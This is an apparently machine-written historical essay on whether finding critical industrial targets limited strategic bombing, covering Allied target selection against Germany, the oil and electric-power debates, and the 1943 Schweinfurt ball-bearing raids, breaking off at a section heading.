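# Was finding the critical industrial target ever the limit in strategic strike campaigns?

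## What would it mean for target identification to be the bottleneck?

A strategic strike campaign is a sustained series of attacks on the industry, energy, transport or arsenal behind an enemy's forces, rather than on troops in battle. In October 1917 the Italian aircraft manufacturer Giovanni Caproni and Giulio Douhet, an army officer, told the U.S. Air Service that massed night raids on factories deep inside Germany and Austria could cut the enemy's war production while Allied production went on growing. Air forces have mounted such campaigns from the Second World War to the wars in Ukraine and Iran in the 2020s. In every one, planners have had to choose among targets, because a modern economy contains far more factories, power stations and rail yards than any force can attack.

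Planners have long hoped that destroying a short list of targets would be enough. A critical node is a facility or link whose loss is expected to stop much more activity than its own output accounts for. If every war economy rests on a few such nodes, and the attacker's main difficulty is finding them, then better knowledge would help more than additional bombers. There would also be a strong case for using artificial intelligence to sift open-source intelligence, meaning public or commercial material such as satellite pictures, maps and trade records. That case is much weaker if the main difficulty is hitting the nodes or dealing with what the enemy does afterwards.

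### The industrial web

The Air Corps Tactical School, where the U.S. Army trained its air officers between the world wars, developed the hope most fully. Donald Wilson, an instructor who had worked for American railroads as a civilian, knew that losing a few links could disrupt a whole rail system. In 1933 he began to teach that other industries might be disrupted the same way. Soon afterward, a shortage of a specialized propeller spring made by a single firm nullified a large part of the country's aircraft production. Wilson's colleagues looked for other items as critical as the spring, and their ideas became known as the industrial web theory.

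In his memoir *Integrating Strategy, Air Doctrines, and War Plans*, Haywood Hansell, one of the school's instructors, reduces its thinking to five premises. Great powers depend on large industrial and economic systems. Those systems contain critical points, and bombs can hit them accurately enough to break the systems down. Massed bombers can get through the defenses without unacceptable losses. Choosing the right targets and destroying them can fatally weaken the enemy. If the enemy still resists, attacks on cities remain as a last resort.

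Only part of this depends on knowledge. The rest depends on flying, aiming and the enemy's response, about which the instructors had theory but very little evidence. Fighter pilots at the time vigorously disputed the claim about defenses. On repair, the instructors thought it obvious that a competent air force could destroy targets "faster than replacement could be effected".

They could not check the theory against a likely enemy either, because the War Department forbade them to study foreign countries. They studied the United States instead, assuming that any great industrial power would look much the same. They ranked electric power first, followed by transportation, fuel, food distribution and steel. Phillip Meilinger, a retired Air Force pilot and historian, recounts in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Question of What to Target* (2010) that a 1936 study at the school estimated that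 100 well-placed bombs could shut down 75 percent of the northeastern states' generating capacity. He calls the estimate overly optimistic. Much of the optimism comes from counting only well-placed bombs. If one bomb in fifty lands where the crew wants it, bombers would have to drop 5,000.

Muir Fairchild, another instructor, told his students in 1939 that choosing targets was a study for the economist, the statistician and the technical expert rather than the soldier. West (1999), in *Warden and the Air Corps Tactical School*, describes what was supposed to follow. Bombing would reduce the enemy's will or capacity to fight, the population would demand a change, and the government would accept American terms. In his lectures, which survive in *Vital and Vulnerable*, Fairchild likewise expected that losing a fairly small number of economic nodes would paralyze the enemy and drain both its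 will and its means to resist.

The idea persisted after the war it was meant for. In August 1990, soon after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Colonel John Warden and his Pentagon staff drew up a plan for an air campaign against Iraq that focused on a few "centers of gravity", including electricity and retail petroleum. West finds Warden's theory more like the school's than unlike it.

### From attack to result

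A campaign goes through several stages between the decision to attack an industry and any effect on the enemy's army, and it can fail at any of them.

1. Planners choose a target system, which is a group of related facilities that together produce one output, such as oil, ball bearings or rail transport.
2. Intelligence staff locate the facilities that belong to it.
3. Crews or missiles reach those facilities and hit them.
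4. The damage causes a lasting loss of output. Here the enemy has a say, through repair, through substitution (replacing a lost input with another material, design, supplier or method) and through the cushion, meaning the stocks, spare capacity and civilian use that can absorb a loss before military output falls.
5. The loss turns into a military effect: fewer aircraft flying, tanks without fuel, shells that do not arrive.

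The American planners of 1941 gave these stages very unequal attention. Four former instructors of the school, Hansell among them, wrote the first American plan for an air war against Germany, with a list of 154 targets. According to Barry Watts's 1984 study of the foundations of American air doctrine, they estimated how many hits each target needed, then multiplied the bombing errors that crews made on peacetime ranges by 2.25 to allow for combat. This gave a probable error of about 1,250 feet, from which they calculated how many bombs would offer a 90 percent chance of enough hits. They also considered which plants Germany would find hardest to replace, disperse or move underground, but for this they relied on judgment rather than a probability table. Watts compares the result to the work of artillery officers laying out fire against inanimate targets, and complains that the planners treated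 war as engineering and left out an enemy who reacts.

### Three meanings of "identifying the target"

People who say that a campaign depends on identifying targets can mean different things. McMorrow (2018), in *Air Power's Missed Opportunity*, a Naval War College paper, explains that American planners now divide a target system into components, components into individual targets, and targets into elements. Identification can fail at any of these levels.

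At the highest level, the attacker has to know which industry matters. Planners now call this work target-system analysis, the study of which target systems matter most to the enemy and which facilities within them to attack. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, distinguishes a target's physical characteristics, which sensors can detect, from its functional ones, meaning what it does and how much the enemy needs it. It warns that analysts can seldom observe the functional characteristics directly and may have to speculate. A photograph of a bearing factory, for example, does not show how many months of bearings its customers hold or whether a plant in a neutral country would take the orders.

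The attacker also has to know where the plants are, which can be easy for one country and hopeless for another. When Hansell set up an economic intelligence section for the Air Corps in 1940, he learned a great deal about German power stations from New York banks that had lent the money to build them and had kept the drawings. But he found Japan's secrecy impenetrable and could not obtain even recent maps of the country.

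The last question is which part of a plant to hit. It overlaps with weaponeering, which estimates the kind and number of weapons needed to cause a given amount of damage. Hansell's section reached this stage for German electric power and oil, and prepared folders with aiming points and bomb sizes.

The bank drawings showed where plants were and which parts of them to hit, but not which industry to attack, because a drawing of a power station does not show whether the German army would have stalled without it. The same limit applies to any source rich in physical detail. Better pictures help most in locating plants, somewhat in choosing an aiming point, and much less in judging whether the industry is worth attacking.

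### A toy calculation

The bottleneck of a campaign is the stage at which an improvement would add most to the final military result. Suppose, for illustration, that the success rate is 0.7 for choosing and locating targets combined, 0.2 for hitting them, 0.4 for turning hits into a lasting loss of output, and 0.5 for turning that loss into a military effect. Of every 1,000 tons of bombs, 700 are aimed at targets worth attacking, 140 hit them, 56 cause a lasting loss of output, and 28 have a military effect, so the overall rate, the product of the four, is 0.028.

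| Toy case (invented figures) | Selection | Hitting | Lasting loss | Military effect | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.028 |
| Perfect selection | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.040 |
| Hit rate doubled | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.056 |
| Selection and hitting swapped | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.028 |
| Swapped, then perfect selection | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.140 |

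Perfect selection would raise the result from 0.028 to 0.04, so better selection can add at most 43 percent. Doubling the hit rate to 0.4 would raise the result to 0.056 and still leave room for improvement. Doubling the success rate of any stage would double the result, but selection already succeeds seven times in ten, so its rate cannot double.

The swapped case also starts at 0.028, but perfect target selection now multiplies the result by five. An attacker who hits nearly everything but chooses targets badly gets the same small result as one who chooses well but seldom hits. A campaign's poor result is therefore not enough to identify its bottleneck, which can also change as weapons improve. Guided weapons raise the hit rate, which makes good target selection more valuable than it was for the bomber crews of 1943.

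If perfect target selection cost almost nothing and doubling the hit rate required a new fleet of aircraft, a sensible commander would buy the better selection first, even if selection were not the bottleneck. So a selection tool can be well worth having because it is cheap, even if it doesn't make strikes "much more effective".

### Why the real stages are not independent

Multiplying the rates treats the stages as independent, but in practice they affect one another, in ways that can help or hurt the attacker.

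Planners choose targets with their weapons in mind. Hansell recalls that the school's planning form told officers to leave aside any task beyond their force's capability. A force that bombs inaccurately has to pass over small plants, however critical, so better accuracy also widens the choice of targets. Knowledge likewise helps after a target has been selected. An attacker who knows which part of a plant takes longest to replace does more lasting damage with the same number of hits. The toy calculation understates the value of knowledge because it includes only the benefit at the selection stage.

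The enemy's officials usually know which plants are critical, and they can put guns around them, build up stocks or spread the work out. Choosing the right target then lowers the odds of success at every later stage. McMorrow describes how German aircraft makers went from 27 production centers to 729 smaller plants between 1942 and 1944. Dispersal made the industry much harder to bomb, but parts had to travel between the new sites, so aircraft production depended more heavily on the railways. Attacks on aircraft plants had made the railways a more valuable target, so an accurate target list could go out of date because the bombing was having an effect.

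Timing also makes the simple multiplication inaccurate. If repairs take six weeks after each raid, a raid every four weeks keeps the plant shut all the time, and a raid every eight weeks keeps it shut three quarters of the time. Halving the number of raids therefore loses only a quarter of the effect, because the more frequent raids hit a plant that is still under repair. The attacker also needs good damage assessment, meaning an estimate of what a strike destroyed and how much output was lost, or the second raid goes to the wrong place or comes at the wrong time.

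### Four tests for a real campaign

We can't get success rates like those in the toy calculation from the historical record, but four simpler questions serve much of the same purpose. They apply to both Schweinfurt in 1943 and Iran in 2026.

- Was the target already on the planners' list?
- Did the weapons hit it?
- Did output fall for long?
- Did the enemy's forces feel it?

If a critical plant or industry never appeared on the target list, identification failed, and better intelligence might have changed the outcome. If it was on the list but the bombers could not reach it or their bombs missed, more analysis would not have helped much. If the weapons hit but output soon recovered, the likely causes are repair, the cushion or adaptation, which covers everything a defender changes in response to attack. Sometimes output falls and stays down but the enemy fights on as before, because stocks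 last longer than the battle or the forces do not need the product very much.

That last outcome is hard to classify. It may be an identification failure discovered late, if the planners picked the wrong industry. That depends on whether a better target existed and whether the attacker could have known about it then. If both are true, better analysis would have helped. If every available industry had a similar cushion, the planners could not have chosen better. A target's rank on the list also matters, since listing a plant ninety-fifth and never attacking it had no effect on the campaign.

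Each of these verdicts depends on a comparison nobody can make, between the war as it happened and the same war with the bombs sent elsewhere or not sent at all. Meilinger gives the example of early 1944, when the British and American experts best informed about the German economy looked at the same data, and the British recommended attacking railways while the Americans recommended oil. The disagreement continued after the war. One historian who went through the German railway records concluded that coal, which moved mostly by rail, was the key commodity. An official historian of British intelligence, working from intercepted German signals, favored oil, and Hansell argued in his memoirs for electricity.

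The evidence also gets weaker at later steps in the chain. Target lists survive in archives, and reconnaissance photographs show where the bombs fell, so the first two tests usually have firm answers. Measuring output requires the enemy's own records, which are mostly out of reach for a recent war. What an army would have done with the fuel or shells it never received is always an inference. The best substitute for the missing comparison is a case where an attacker strikes the same target system twice, before and after a change in accuracy or in the weight of attack, since the planners' knowledge stays roughly constant while their ability to hit targets improves. Even then, the enemy's stocks, defenses and front lines will have changed between the strikes, so the comparison only narrows the range of plausible answers.

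## How did Allied planners choose German targets, and how good were their choices?

The four officers who wrote the 1941 plan had little intelligence, so they relied on what they had taught at the Tactical School. They ranked German transport, electric power and oil directly below the German air force as targets. Over the next two years, larger and better informed staffs studied the German economy industry by industry and ranked transport and electric power lower. Late in the war, the Allies attacked oil and transport with great effect. The later staffs may have ranked transport and electric power lower because they misread the German economy, or because the bombers of 1943 could not have attacked these systems anyway.

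### Who chose the targets

British officials started first. *Targeting Organizations* (Schmidt, 1993) describes a subcommittee that began ranking German industrial targets in 1936. During the war the Ministry of Economic Warfare collected many reports on German industry, but its analysts used them mainly to judge the overall state of the economy. RAF Bomber Command attacked whole urban areas by night, which required much less detail about targets than the Americans wanted.

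In September 1942 American scholars in London formed the Economic Objectives Unit, also known as the Enemy Objectives Unit, to advise the Eighth Air Force, the American bomber force in England. Most came from the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency. Much of what follows about the unit's methods comes from *The Beginnings of Air Targeting* by the economist W. W. Rostow, who belonged to the unit. He took sides in the disputes he describes, especially in favor of bombing oil targets.

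The Committee of Operations Analysts, based in Washington, traced its origin to December 3, 1942, in its own 1944 record, *History of the Organization*. That day Muir Fairchild, the former Tactical School instructor who was now a general, visited a colleague's office and asked how air attack could damage Germany enough to make an invasion possible within about a year. Six days later Henry Arnold, the commander of the Army Air Forces, signed an order for a study.

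The members included Elihu Root Jr., a New York lawyer, Edward Earle, a historian at Princeton's Institute for Advanced Study, and Thomas Lamont of the bank J. P. Morgan. They recruited people from industry to run the detailed studies. The man in charge of electrical equipment, for example, had 14 years' experience in Germany, up to 1940. Even so, *The CBO Plan*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, calls it strange that the committee itself had no specialist in industrial engineering or management.

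Relations among these bodies were often poor. Schmidt writes that analysts became attached to particular strategies and sometimes withheld data that did not support their arguments.

### How the London economists worked

The unit began with single factories and wrote 285 aiming-point reports in 18 months. Each report set out what every building did, how much the plant mattered to its industry, how fast it would recover, and which sections bombers should destroy for the largest and longest loss of output. The analysts used reports from the ground, interrogations of prisoners and aerial photographs. They also visited at least one British factory that used the same process and asked the manager which parts were most vulnerable.

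British intelligence officers thought the analysts' interest in particular buildings overoptimistic and even faintly morbid. Rostow concedes they had a point. American bombers flew in formation and dropped their bombs in a pattern larger than most factories, so crews could usually just aim at the center of the plant. The analysts therefore already knew more about single buildings than the bombers could use.

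The reports did not help anyone decide which industry to attack. At the end of 1942 a British handbook recommended hitting the largest plants in a variety of industries, without explaining why. The American air staff asked the unit the old industrial web question of which industries the whole German economy depended on. By January 1943 the unit had replaced both approaches with its own theory.

Its starting point was an explicit military aim that fitted the strategy and timetable of the war. Weakening the enemy's economy in general did not qualify. Planners were then to compare target systems by the damage they could expect for the effort spent. They had to allow for the cushion, because a resourceful economy can shift losses away from its armed forces. They were to concentrate on the fewest targets that would achieve the aim and keep attacking until the whole system stayed crippled.

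### The turnover calculation

The unit needed figures to compare industries, so its members badgered British ministries for data on German production, stocks and losses. The figures were accurate only to an order of magnitude. In April 1943 the unit used them to estimate how soon a loss of production would affect the front.

| Weapon | First-line strength | Monthly production | Monthly wastage | Turnover time |
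|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational aircraft | 5,000 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 4 months |
| Fighters alone | 2,000 | 650 | 650 | 3 months |
| Tanks | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 months |
| Submarines | 300 | 22 | 6 | 50 months |
| Army trucks | 400,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 50 months |

Turnover time is a force's strength divided by its monthly wastage, which counts losses of every kind. For aircraft it was 5,000 divided by 1,300, or 3.8 months, which the analysts rounded to 4. If production stopped and losses continued at the same rate, the force would be gone in that many months. It would be halved in half that time, which was about six weeks for fighters and five months for tanks.

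Attacking a component such as ball bearings would take longer to have an effect, because factories could keep building weapons from parts in stock and in the pipeline. On what it called optimistic assumptions, the unit estimated five months from the end of bearing production to a 50 percent cut in fighter strength, and nine months for tanks. Subtracting the six weeks from the five months leaves an implied cushion of three and a half to four months, more than two-thirds of the predicted delay for fighters. The analysts had to estimate this cushion from outside Germany. The calculation also assumes constant monthly losses, although an air force with half its fighters left would probably lose fewer each month.

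The table was rough but useful. Bombing factories made most sense for weapons that wore out quickly, such as aircraft, and very little sense for submarines. Germany had 300 submarines and was building 22 and losing 6 each month, so even a total halt in building would have left 294 a month later. The unit concluded that the Allies should sink submarines at sea rather than bomb the shipyards. It also told Arnold that any attack on a component industry should begin as long before the invasion as possible.

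### What the Washington committee recommended

The committee in Washington asked similar questions about the minimum the enemy needed of each product, how much German-held Europe could make if it used every plant, and how long lost production would take to affect the front. It judged industries such as steel and machine tools to be too many steps from the finished weapon, which would give Germany time to adjust.

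Ball bearings were missing from the committee's first ranking of industries. At a party given by the Swedish minister in December 1942, an executive of the bearing maker SKF in Philadelphia asked the organizer who wrote the committee's record why the Air Corps did not knock out the plants at Schweinfurt. The organizer passed the idea to the editor of the trade journal *Machinery*, who was studying machine tools for the committee, and by the end of the month the editor had concluded that bearings were the best target in the field. In London, the Eighth Air Force had told Rostow's unit in November that it was interested in bearings. Staffs on both sides of the Atlantic had noticed this potentially critical target within a few weeks of each other.

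The committee reported on March 8, 1943 that destroying some sixty targets, and keeping them out of action, would gravely impair the Axis war effort in western Europe and might paralyze it. It declined to predict when an invasion would become possible, because it did not know how many bombers would be available and there was too little combat experience to judge their accuracy and losses.

In England, a joint review group from the Air Ministry, the Ministry of Economic Warfare, the RAF and the Eighth Air Force called the report "a magnificent piece of work", but the ministry doubted some of its details. The Washington committee had ranked grinding wheels fourth. The ministry objected that Germany had many plants making them and probably considerable stocks, and grinding wheels did not appear on the final list.

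### Five lists compared

The table below follows McMorrow's comparison of five wartime target lists. Some lower ranks come from the 1942 plan's own summary, *Requirements for Air Ascendancy*, and from the official history. The committee's rank for electric power comes from the *Execution and Evaluation* chapter of Hansell's memoirs. McMorrow dates the fourth list to October 1943, but the Allied chiefs approved that plan in May and ordered it into effect in June.

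| Target system | August 1941 | August 1942 | Committee, March 1943 | Bomber offensive plan, 1943 | September 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German air force and aircraft industry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Varied |
| Submarine yards | – | 2 | 7 | 2 | – |
| Transport | 2 | 3 | 9 | – | Varied |
| Electric power | 3 | 4 | 13 | – | – |
| Oil | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Ball bearings | – | – | 2 | 3 | – |
| Rubber | – | 7 | 6 | 5 | – |
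| Military vehicles | – | – | 8 | 6 | 2 (with ordnance depots) |

The sources disagree on some of the rankings. Hansell, who helped write the 1941 plan, says it ranked electric power second, ahead of transport. The official historians put submarine yards first in the original 1943 list, but the aircraft industry had taken first place by June, when the order went out.

The high priority given to submarine yards had little to do with industrial analysis. The committee had deep misgivings about bombing the yards and estimated that destroying all of them at once would not reduce the operating fleet for about a year. Despite this good analysis, the commanders kept the yards high on the list, probably because the shipping crisis in the Atlantic had reached its peak that spring.

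Aircraft engines are a similar case. The London unit found that engine plants were a better target than airframe plants, which had few specialized installations to destroy. But much of the engine industry was around Berlin, which the Americans did not expect to reach before late 1943, so they attacked airframes first. Investigators found after the war that German manufacturers did indeed have much more spare capacity in airframes than in engines.

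### Oil and transport set aside

In January 1943 the Allied leaders, meeting at Casablanca, issued a directive that ranked transport third and oil fourth among the bombers' objectives. The target specialists in London soon agreed to set both aside for the time being. Rostow explains that a serious attack on either would have involved "literally hundreds of targets", far more than the force available that year could handle. In the last week of February 1944, American bombers dropped about the same weight of bombs as the Eighth Air Force had dropped in its whole first year.

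This reasoning is convincing for the railways. The committee's transport specialist calculated that bombers would have to destroy at least 17,500 locomotives to reach even a theoretical breaking point. The final report said that the system had no key points whose loss would be decisive, and that only widespread and sustained attack would overcome its ability to repair and reroute. McMorrow is right that planners ranked transport ever lower while German industry came to depend on it more. But the official historians think that bombing the railways very probably could not have worked until the Allies had a much larger force, and armies in a position to exploit the disorder.

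The decision on oil was closer. The committee estimated that destroying 13 synthetic fuel plants would remove about a quarter of Germany's oil supply and two-thirds of its aviation gasoline, and that also destroying 26 refineries would cut supplies by 90 percent. That made 39 targets rather than hundreds, although crews would have had to bomb each one repeatedly. Other factors counted against oil. The 1943 plan made the attack depend on first striking the Romanian refineries at Ploesti from Mediterranean bases. The committee believed, on poor intelligence, that Germany had enough spare refining capacity to offset some of the initial damage. And the RAF's raids on oil in 1940 and 1941 had accomplished so little that many officers distrusted anyone who recommended oil targets.

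Rostow's unit returned to oil in a draft plan of February 28, 1944. It counted 23 synthetic plants and 31 refineries, which together accounted for over 90 percent of output. The unit explained that attacking a system of 50 to 60 targets had seemed beyond the air forces' capabilities, but might now be possible because bombing and air combat had weakened the German fighter force. The analysts had known about oil all along, and it moved up the list mainly because the bombers could now reach it.

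### A stretched economy and a mirror image

Early in the war, the planners wrongly assumed that Germany's economy was already working at full capacity, so that any loss would hurt the army at once. American planners wrote that the German railways were "taxed to [their] maximum capacity", but within six months closer studies suggested that about 30 percent of rail traffic was not essential to the war.

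The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1945), which drew on captured records and interviews with German officials, found slack throughout the economy. Many factories ran a single shift, relatively few women had entered industry, and civilian consumption stayed high in the early years. Machinery was plentiful, so managers could often replace a damaged machine with an idle one. Armaments production tripled under Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in early 1942. By 1943 the committee was asking how little Germany could manage with, but it still underestimated the slack in bearings.

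Much of this came from mirror-imaging, the assumption that an enemy does things the way one's own country does. Like the Tactical School before it, the committee studied American factories as stand-ins for foreign ones. American manufacturers replaced machine tools often and kept few in reserve, but German firms treated them as long-term investments and had built up ample stocks. German industry as a whole never came close to running short of machine tools during the war.

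American experts could also mislead analysts about their own country. In 1942, before the committee existed, the Army Air Forces' target intelligence staff asked U.S. railwaymen how much capacity the country could lose. They said the railways were already strained and any cut would be serious. Further study put the tolerable loss at almost a third. The railwaymen had described all the traffic the system carried, when the analysts needed to know how much of it the war required.

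The most damaging mistakes concerned the links between industries. The committee studied synthetic oil, synthetic rubber and nitrogen separately, but in Germany they formed a single complex. Rubber plants took gas or hydrogen from oil plants, and the oil plants made much of the nitrogen used in explosives. The official historians conclude that all three industries might have been early targets if the committee had understood how closely they were connected. When the Allies bombed the oil plants, they also cut nitrogen and rubber output without planning to.

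McMorrow finds the same failure in transport. Coal generated about 80 percent of Germany's electricity, and railways carried about 90 percent of the coal, so attacks on the railways also threatened electricity output. The financiers' records from which Hansell had learned so much about the electrical system covered power distribution but not fuel supply. Aerial photographs showed craters in a rail yard but not how much traffic still passed through it. The clearest evidence of this link came from French railway records that the Allies captured in Paris in August 1944, which showed coal shipments and electricity output falling together.

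### The argument over electric power

Electric power fell furthest in priority. On December 21, 1942, less than two weeks after the committee first met, its members heard that Germany's intricate grid made a general attack impracticable, and that bombers could do substantial damage only by isolating particular regions. The March report kept to this view, reasoning that industries drew on pooled networks, so destroying one power station would rarely stop any of them. The committee thought that destroying 32 targets could largely eliminate heavy industry in the Rhine-Ruhr area, but it doubted the value of attacking power as a whole. British experience in the Blitz also made it doubt that bombs did much lasting harm to power stations.

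The Strategic Bombing Survey found that the planners' belief about the grid was "incorrect". Germany had been short of electricity since the war began, and secret minutes show officials worrying that the Allies would discover how vulnerable the system was. Generating plants were also slow to repair. The survey concluded that attacking them as soon as they came within range would have seriously affected war production.

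Speer agreed after the war that Germany's electricity system was vulnerable. He pointed out that electricity could not be stockpiled, so there were no reserves like those that protected fuel, rubber and bearings. He cited German estimates that losing 60 percent of output would bring down the whole network, and that destroying 56 targets would be enough. Hansell calculated that 35,000 tons of bombs would have given a 95 percent chance of knocking out two-thirds of the system. American strategic bombers dropped 150,000 tons from March to May 1944, mostly on France.

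There are reasons to discount these claims somewhat. Hansell was defending a plan he had helped to write. Speer said much the same about ball bearings and grinding wheels. He said that only eight small plants made the grinding wheels, while the British had believed there were many. The survey's figures show power capacity as less concentrated than Speer's do. The 45 largest plants had almost 40 percent of capacity, and the Allies would have had to destroy 95 plants to eliminate just over half. They never deliberately attacked the power system, so none of these estimates was tested.

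The planners still made an error of identification. They knew where the power stations were and had them on the list, then removed them partly because they misunderstood how the grid worked. The error probably made little difference before 1944, because even Speer's 56 targets fall within the range that Rostow's unit had thought too large for the air forces until February of that year. From the spring of 1944, a correct understanding of the grid would have given commanders another promising target system, though the same bombers were also needed for oil, the railways and the invasion.

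## Why did the raids on ball-bearing factories not stop German production?

The Allies never tested their doubts about bombing electric power, but they did bomb ball-bearing factories. Ball bearings have hardened balls between two steel rings and let a shaft turn with very little friction. Aircraft engines, tanks, trucks and machine tools all need them. In 1943 American bombers twice attacked Schweinfurt, where Germany made about half of its bearings. The raids cut the town's output by more than half, but the Americans lost almost a hundred aircraft. Speer, the armaments minister, said after the war that no German tank or aircraft had gone unbuilt for lack of bearings.

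### A target that met every condition

Ball bearings had everything the Tactical School's instructors had looked for in a critical node. Germany needed them in huge numbers, and its aviation industry alone used 2.4 million a month, according to *The Cost of Schweinfurt* (Correll, 2010). A handful of plants made most of them, and Allied intelligence knew where all those plants were. Correll credits the five plants in the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt with nearly two-thirds of German production, while the United States Strategic Bombing Survey puts their share at about half.

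The planners also assumed that nothing could replace a ball bearing. Wassily Leontief, an economist who worked for the Office of Strategic Services during the war, had formalized a similar assumption in input-output analysis, which records how much of each industry's product every other industry uses. If those proportions are fixed, losing half of one input halves the output of everything made with it, and the loss passes on to whatever uses those products. Harrison and Voth (2025), in *War of attrition*, call this the dominant framework for choosing precision targets and name ball bearings as one of its two standard cases.

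Because the factories were concentrated, the attack was also urgent. Hansell, who helped plan the bomber offensive, recalls in *Execution and Evaluation* that the planners wanted to strike before the Germans noticed this weakness and dispersed the factories, even if no fighters could yet escort the bombers that far. The plan called for an attack as soon as the Eighth Air Force could send 300 bombers.

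The British Air Ministry wanted RAF Bomber Command to attack Schweinfurt as well. The command's chief, Arthur Harris, dismissed bearings as another of the "panacea targets" that economists kept recommending, and said his crews could not find so small a town at night. Correll thinks Harris objected more because of his own preferences than because of his crews' limits.

### The raids of August and October 1943

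On August 17, 1943, the Eighth Air Force sent 146 bombers to the Messerschmitt fighter plant at Regensburg and 230 to Schweinfurt. The Regensburg force was supposed to draw off the German fighters and fly on to North Africa, and the Schweinfurt force was to follow only minutes behind. Fog kept the Schweinfurt force on the ground for hours, so the German fighters had time to land, refuel and attack again. The Americans lost 60 bombers that day. Most accounts put 36 of them in the Schweinfurt force, but *The Army Air Forces in World War II* gives 24 for Schweinfurt and 36 for Regensburg.

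The crews hit the two main bearing plants with 80 high-explosive bombs. At the Kugelfischer works they destroyed or damaged 663 machines, and the ball department's output fell from 140 tons in July to 69 in August and 50 in September. The Strategic Bombing Survey found that Schweinfurt's total output in September was 35 percent of its earlier level. If the town normally supplied half of Germany's bearings, the country had lost about a third of its supply.

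Speer took the threat very seriously, but he could not move the industry at once because moving the machines would have stopped production altogether. Bearings were so scarce that factories sent men with knapsacks to pick up whatever was ready each day. In his memoirs, Speer recalls asking how soon the enemy would realize that destroying "five or six relatively small targets" could paralyze thousands of armament plants.

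The bombers returned to Schweinfurt on October 14. Of the 291 that set out, 228 bombed the town, and the Germans shot down 60. A crew facing that risk on every mission would have had about one chance in 300 of finishing a 25-mission combat tour. The bombing was more accurate than in August, with 88 direct hits on factory buildings, and Speer estimated that the town's plants lost 67 percent of their capacity. The Allies attacked the plants sixteen times during the war, and no other raid did more damage.

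### Four months without a follow-up

The October raid on Schweinfurt damaged about 10 percent of the machines, but Allied photo interpreters estimated that Germany had lost more than half of its capacity to make bearings, and Arnold told reporters, "Now we have got Schweinfurt." The photographs showed collapsed roofs and walls, but most of the machine tools underneath had survived. Hansell blames the bombs, which were heavy enough to wreck a building but too light to wreck the machinery inside. Correll reports that fewer than a third of those dropped in August weighed 1,000 pounds.

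Industrial analysts urged an early return to Schweinfurt, but commanders believed they had already done decisive damage and could not accept such losses again without fighter escort. The Eighth Air Force did not return for four months.

German officials used the time to disperse the industry. On the morning after the October raid, Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, called an emergency meeting in Berlin and angrily asked why nobody had done so already. According to Gilbert's 1946 article *The Air Offensive Against Germany*, he calmed down when someone reminded him of his promise that the air force would protect the country from such attacks. Dispersal began immediately. By the time the Americans came back on February 24, 1944, the main bearing company had moved 549 machines out of town. *Big Week*, a later chapter of the official history, estimates that Schweinfurt was then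 only about 60 percent as valuable a target as in October. The Americans hit three of the four plants hard, and the RAF dropped a much greater weight of bombs that night. But the ball department, already half dispersed, lost only another 10 percent of its machines.

Speer thought the delay had saved Germany, and wrote in his memoirs that the Allies "threw away success when it was already in their hands". He said after the war that continuous attacks on the bearing industry would have critically weakened arms production after two months and stopped it completely after four.

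Speer had seen the figures at the time, and the Strategic Bombing Survey's staff agreed that follow-up raids might have made the shortage critical. But he had a motive to stress how near the disaster had come, because his ministry had averted it. His estimate also assumes that the factories could not have learned to manage with fewer bearings.

The Eighth Air Force probably could not have kept up such attacks in any case. It averaged 373 heavy bombers and crews ready for combat in September 1943. It would have lost 240 of them in four monthly raids at October's rate of loss, not counting those that came home too badly damaged to fly. The RAF could more realistically have kept up the attacks. Its crews found Schweinfurt in February, helped by fires still burning from the American raid, so Harris was wrong to say that they could never find it at night. No one knows whether they would have hit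 the factories often enough to matter.

### How German industry coped

According to the Strategic Bombing Survey, most of the machine tools survived, so workers could dig them out and restart them or move them somewhere safer. The government appointed a bearings czar with unlimited priority in requisitioning men and materials. Designers changed equipment to use other types of bearing wherever they could, and factories drew on what the survey calls substantial stocks. The official history adds that the Germans looked for finished bearings in Sweden and Switzerland, neutral countries that could still trade with Germany despite the Allied blockade.

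The bombers hit a target on their list, and bearing output stayed low for months. The Kugelfischer ball department did not begin to recover until November 1943, and the industry did not return to its earlier output until the autumn of 1944. But the survey found "no evidence" of "any measurable effect on essential war production", and the German army and air force were hardly affected.

Germany's stocks of ball bearings may be one reason, but the sources disagree about how large they were. Speer recalled enough to last six to eight weeks, about half of what the London economists' figures implied. According to *Big Week*, the original Allied estimates were too optimistic because the stocks were too large, the aircraft industry already had too many parts in its pipeline, and factories had too much room to economize.

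### How long does a stock last?

Suppose an industry uses 100 units of bearings a month and holds 400 in stock. Bombing cuts deliveries to 60 units a month, so the industry takes the other 40 from stock, which would last 10 months. If repair crews restore full bearing production after six months, the industry has used 240 units of its stock and still has 160. It never runs short, even though the bombing cut deliveries by 40 percent for half a year.

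| Stock example (invented figures) | Supply lost | Reduction in use | Months until the stock runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months' stock | 40% | none | 10 |
| Four months' stock | 40% | 20% | 20 |
| Four months' stock | 70% | none | 5.7 |
| Four months' stock | 70% | 20% | 8 |
| Four months' stock | 100% | none | 4 |
| Six weeks' stock | 40% | none | 3.5 |

Factories draw on their stock only to cover the gap between what they use and what they receive. If they use 100 units a month and receive 60, they draw 40 from stock. If they cut their use by a fifth, they draw only 20, and the stock lasts twice as long. The London economists' five-month timetable was too short for the raids that actually took place because it assumed that bearing production stopped completely. With only a third of supply gone, a four-month stock would last about a year.

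Speer's lower estimate of the stock allows a rough check on how far stocks alone kept production going. If Germany lost 38 percent of its bearing production after the August raid, as Speer reports, the eight weeks before the October raid would have used up about three weeks' worth of stock, leaving three to five. If it then lost 67 percent, the rest would have run out between the middle of November and early December 1943. The 67 percent figure overstates the national loss, since Speer was describing Schweinfurt alone. Hansell calls it a close call, with factories sending motorcycle messengers to Schweinfurt for single cases of bearings. But Speer insists that no weapon went unbuilt, so if his figure for the stocks is right, repairs, imports or more economical use must have made up the difference.

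### Which uses give way first

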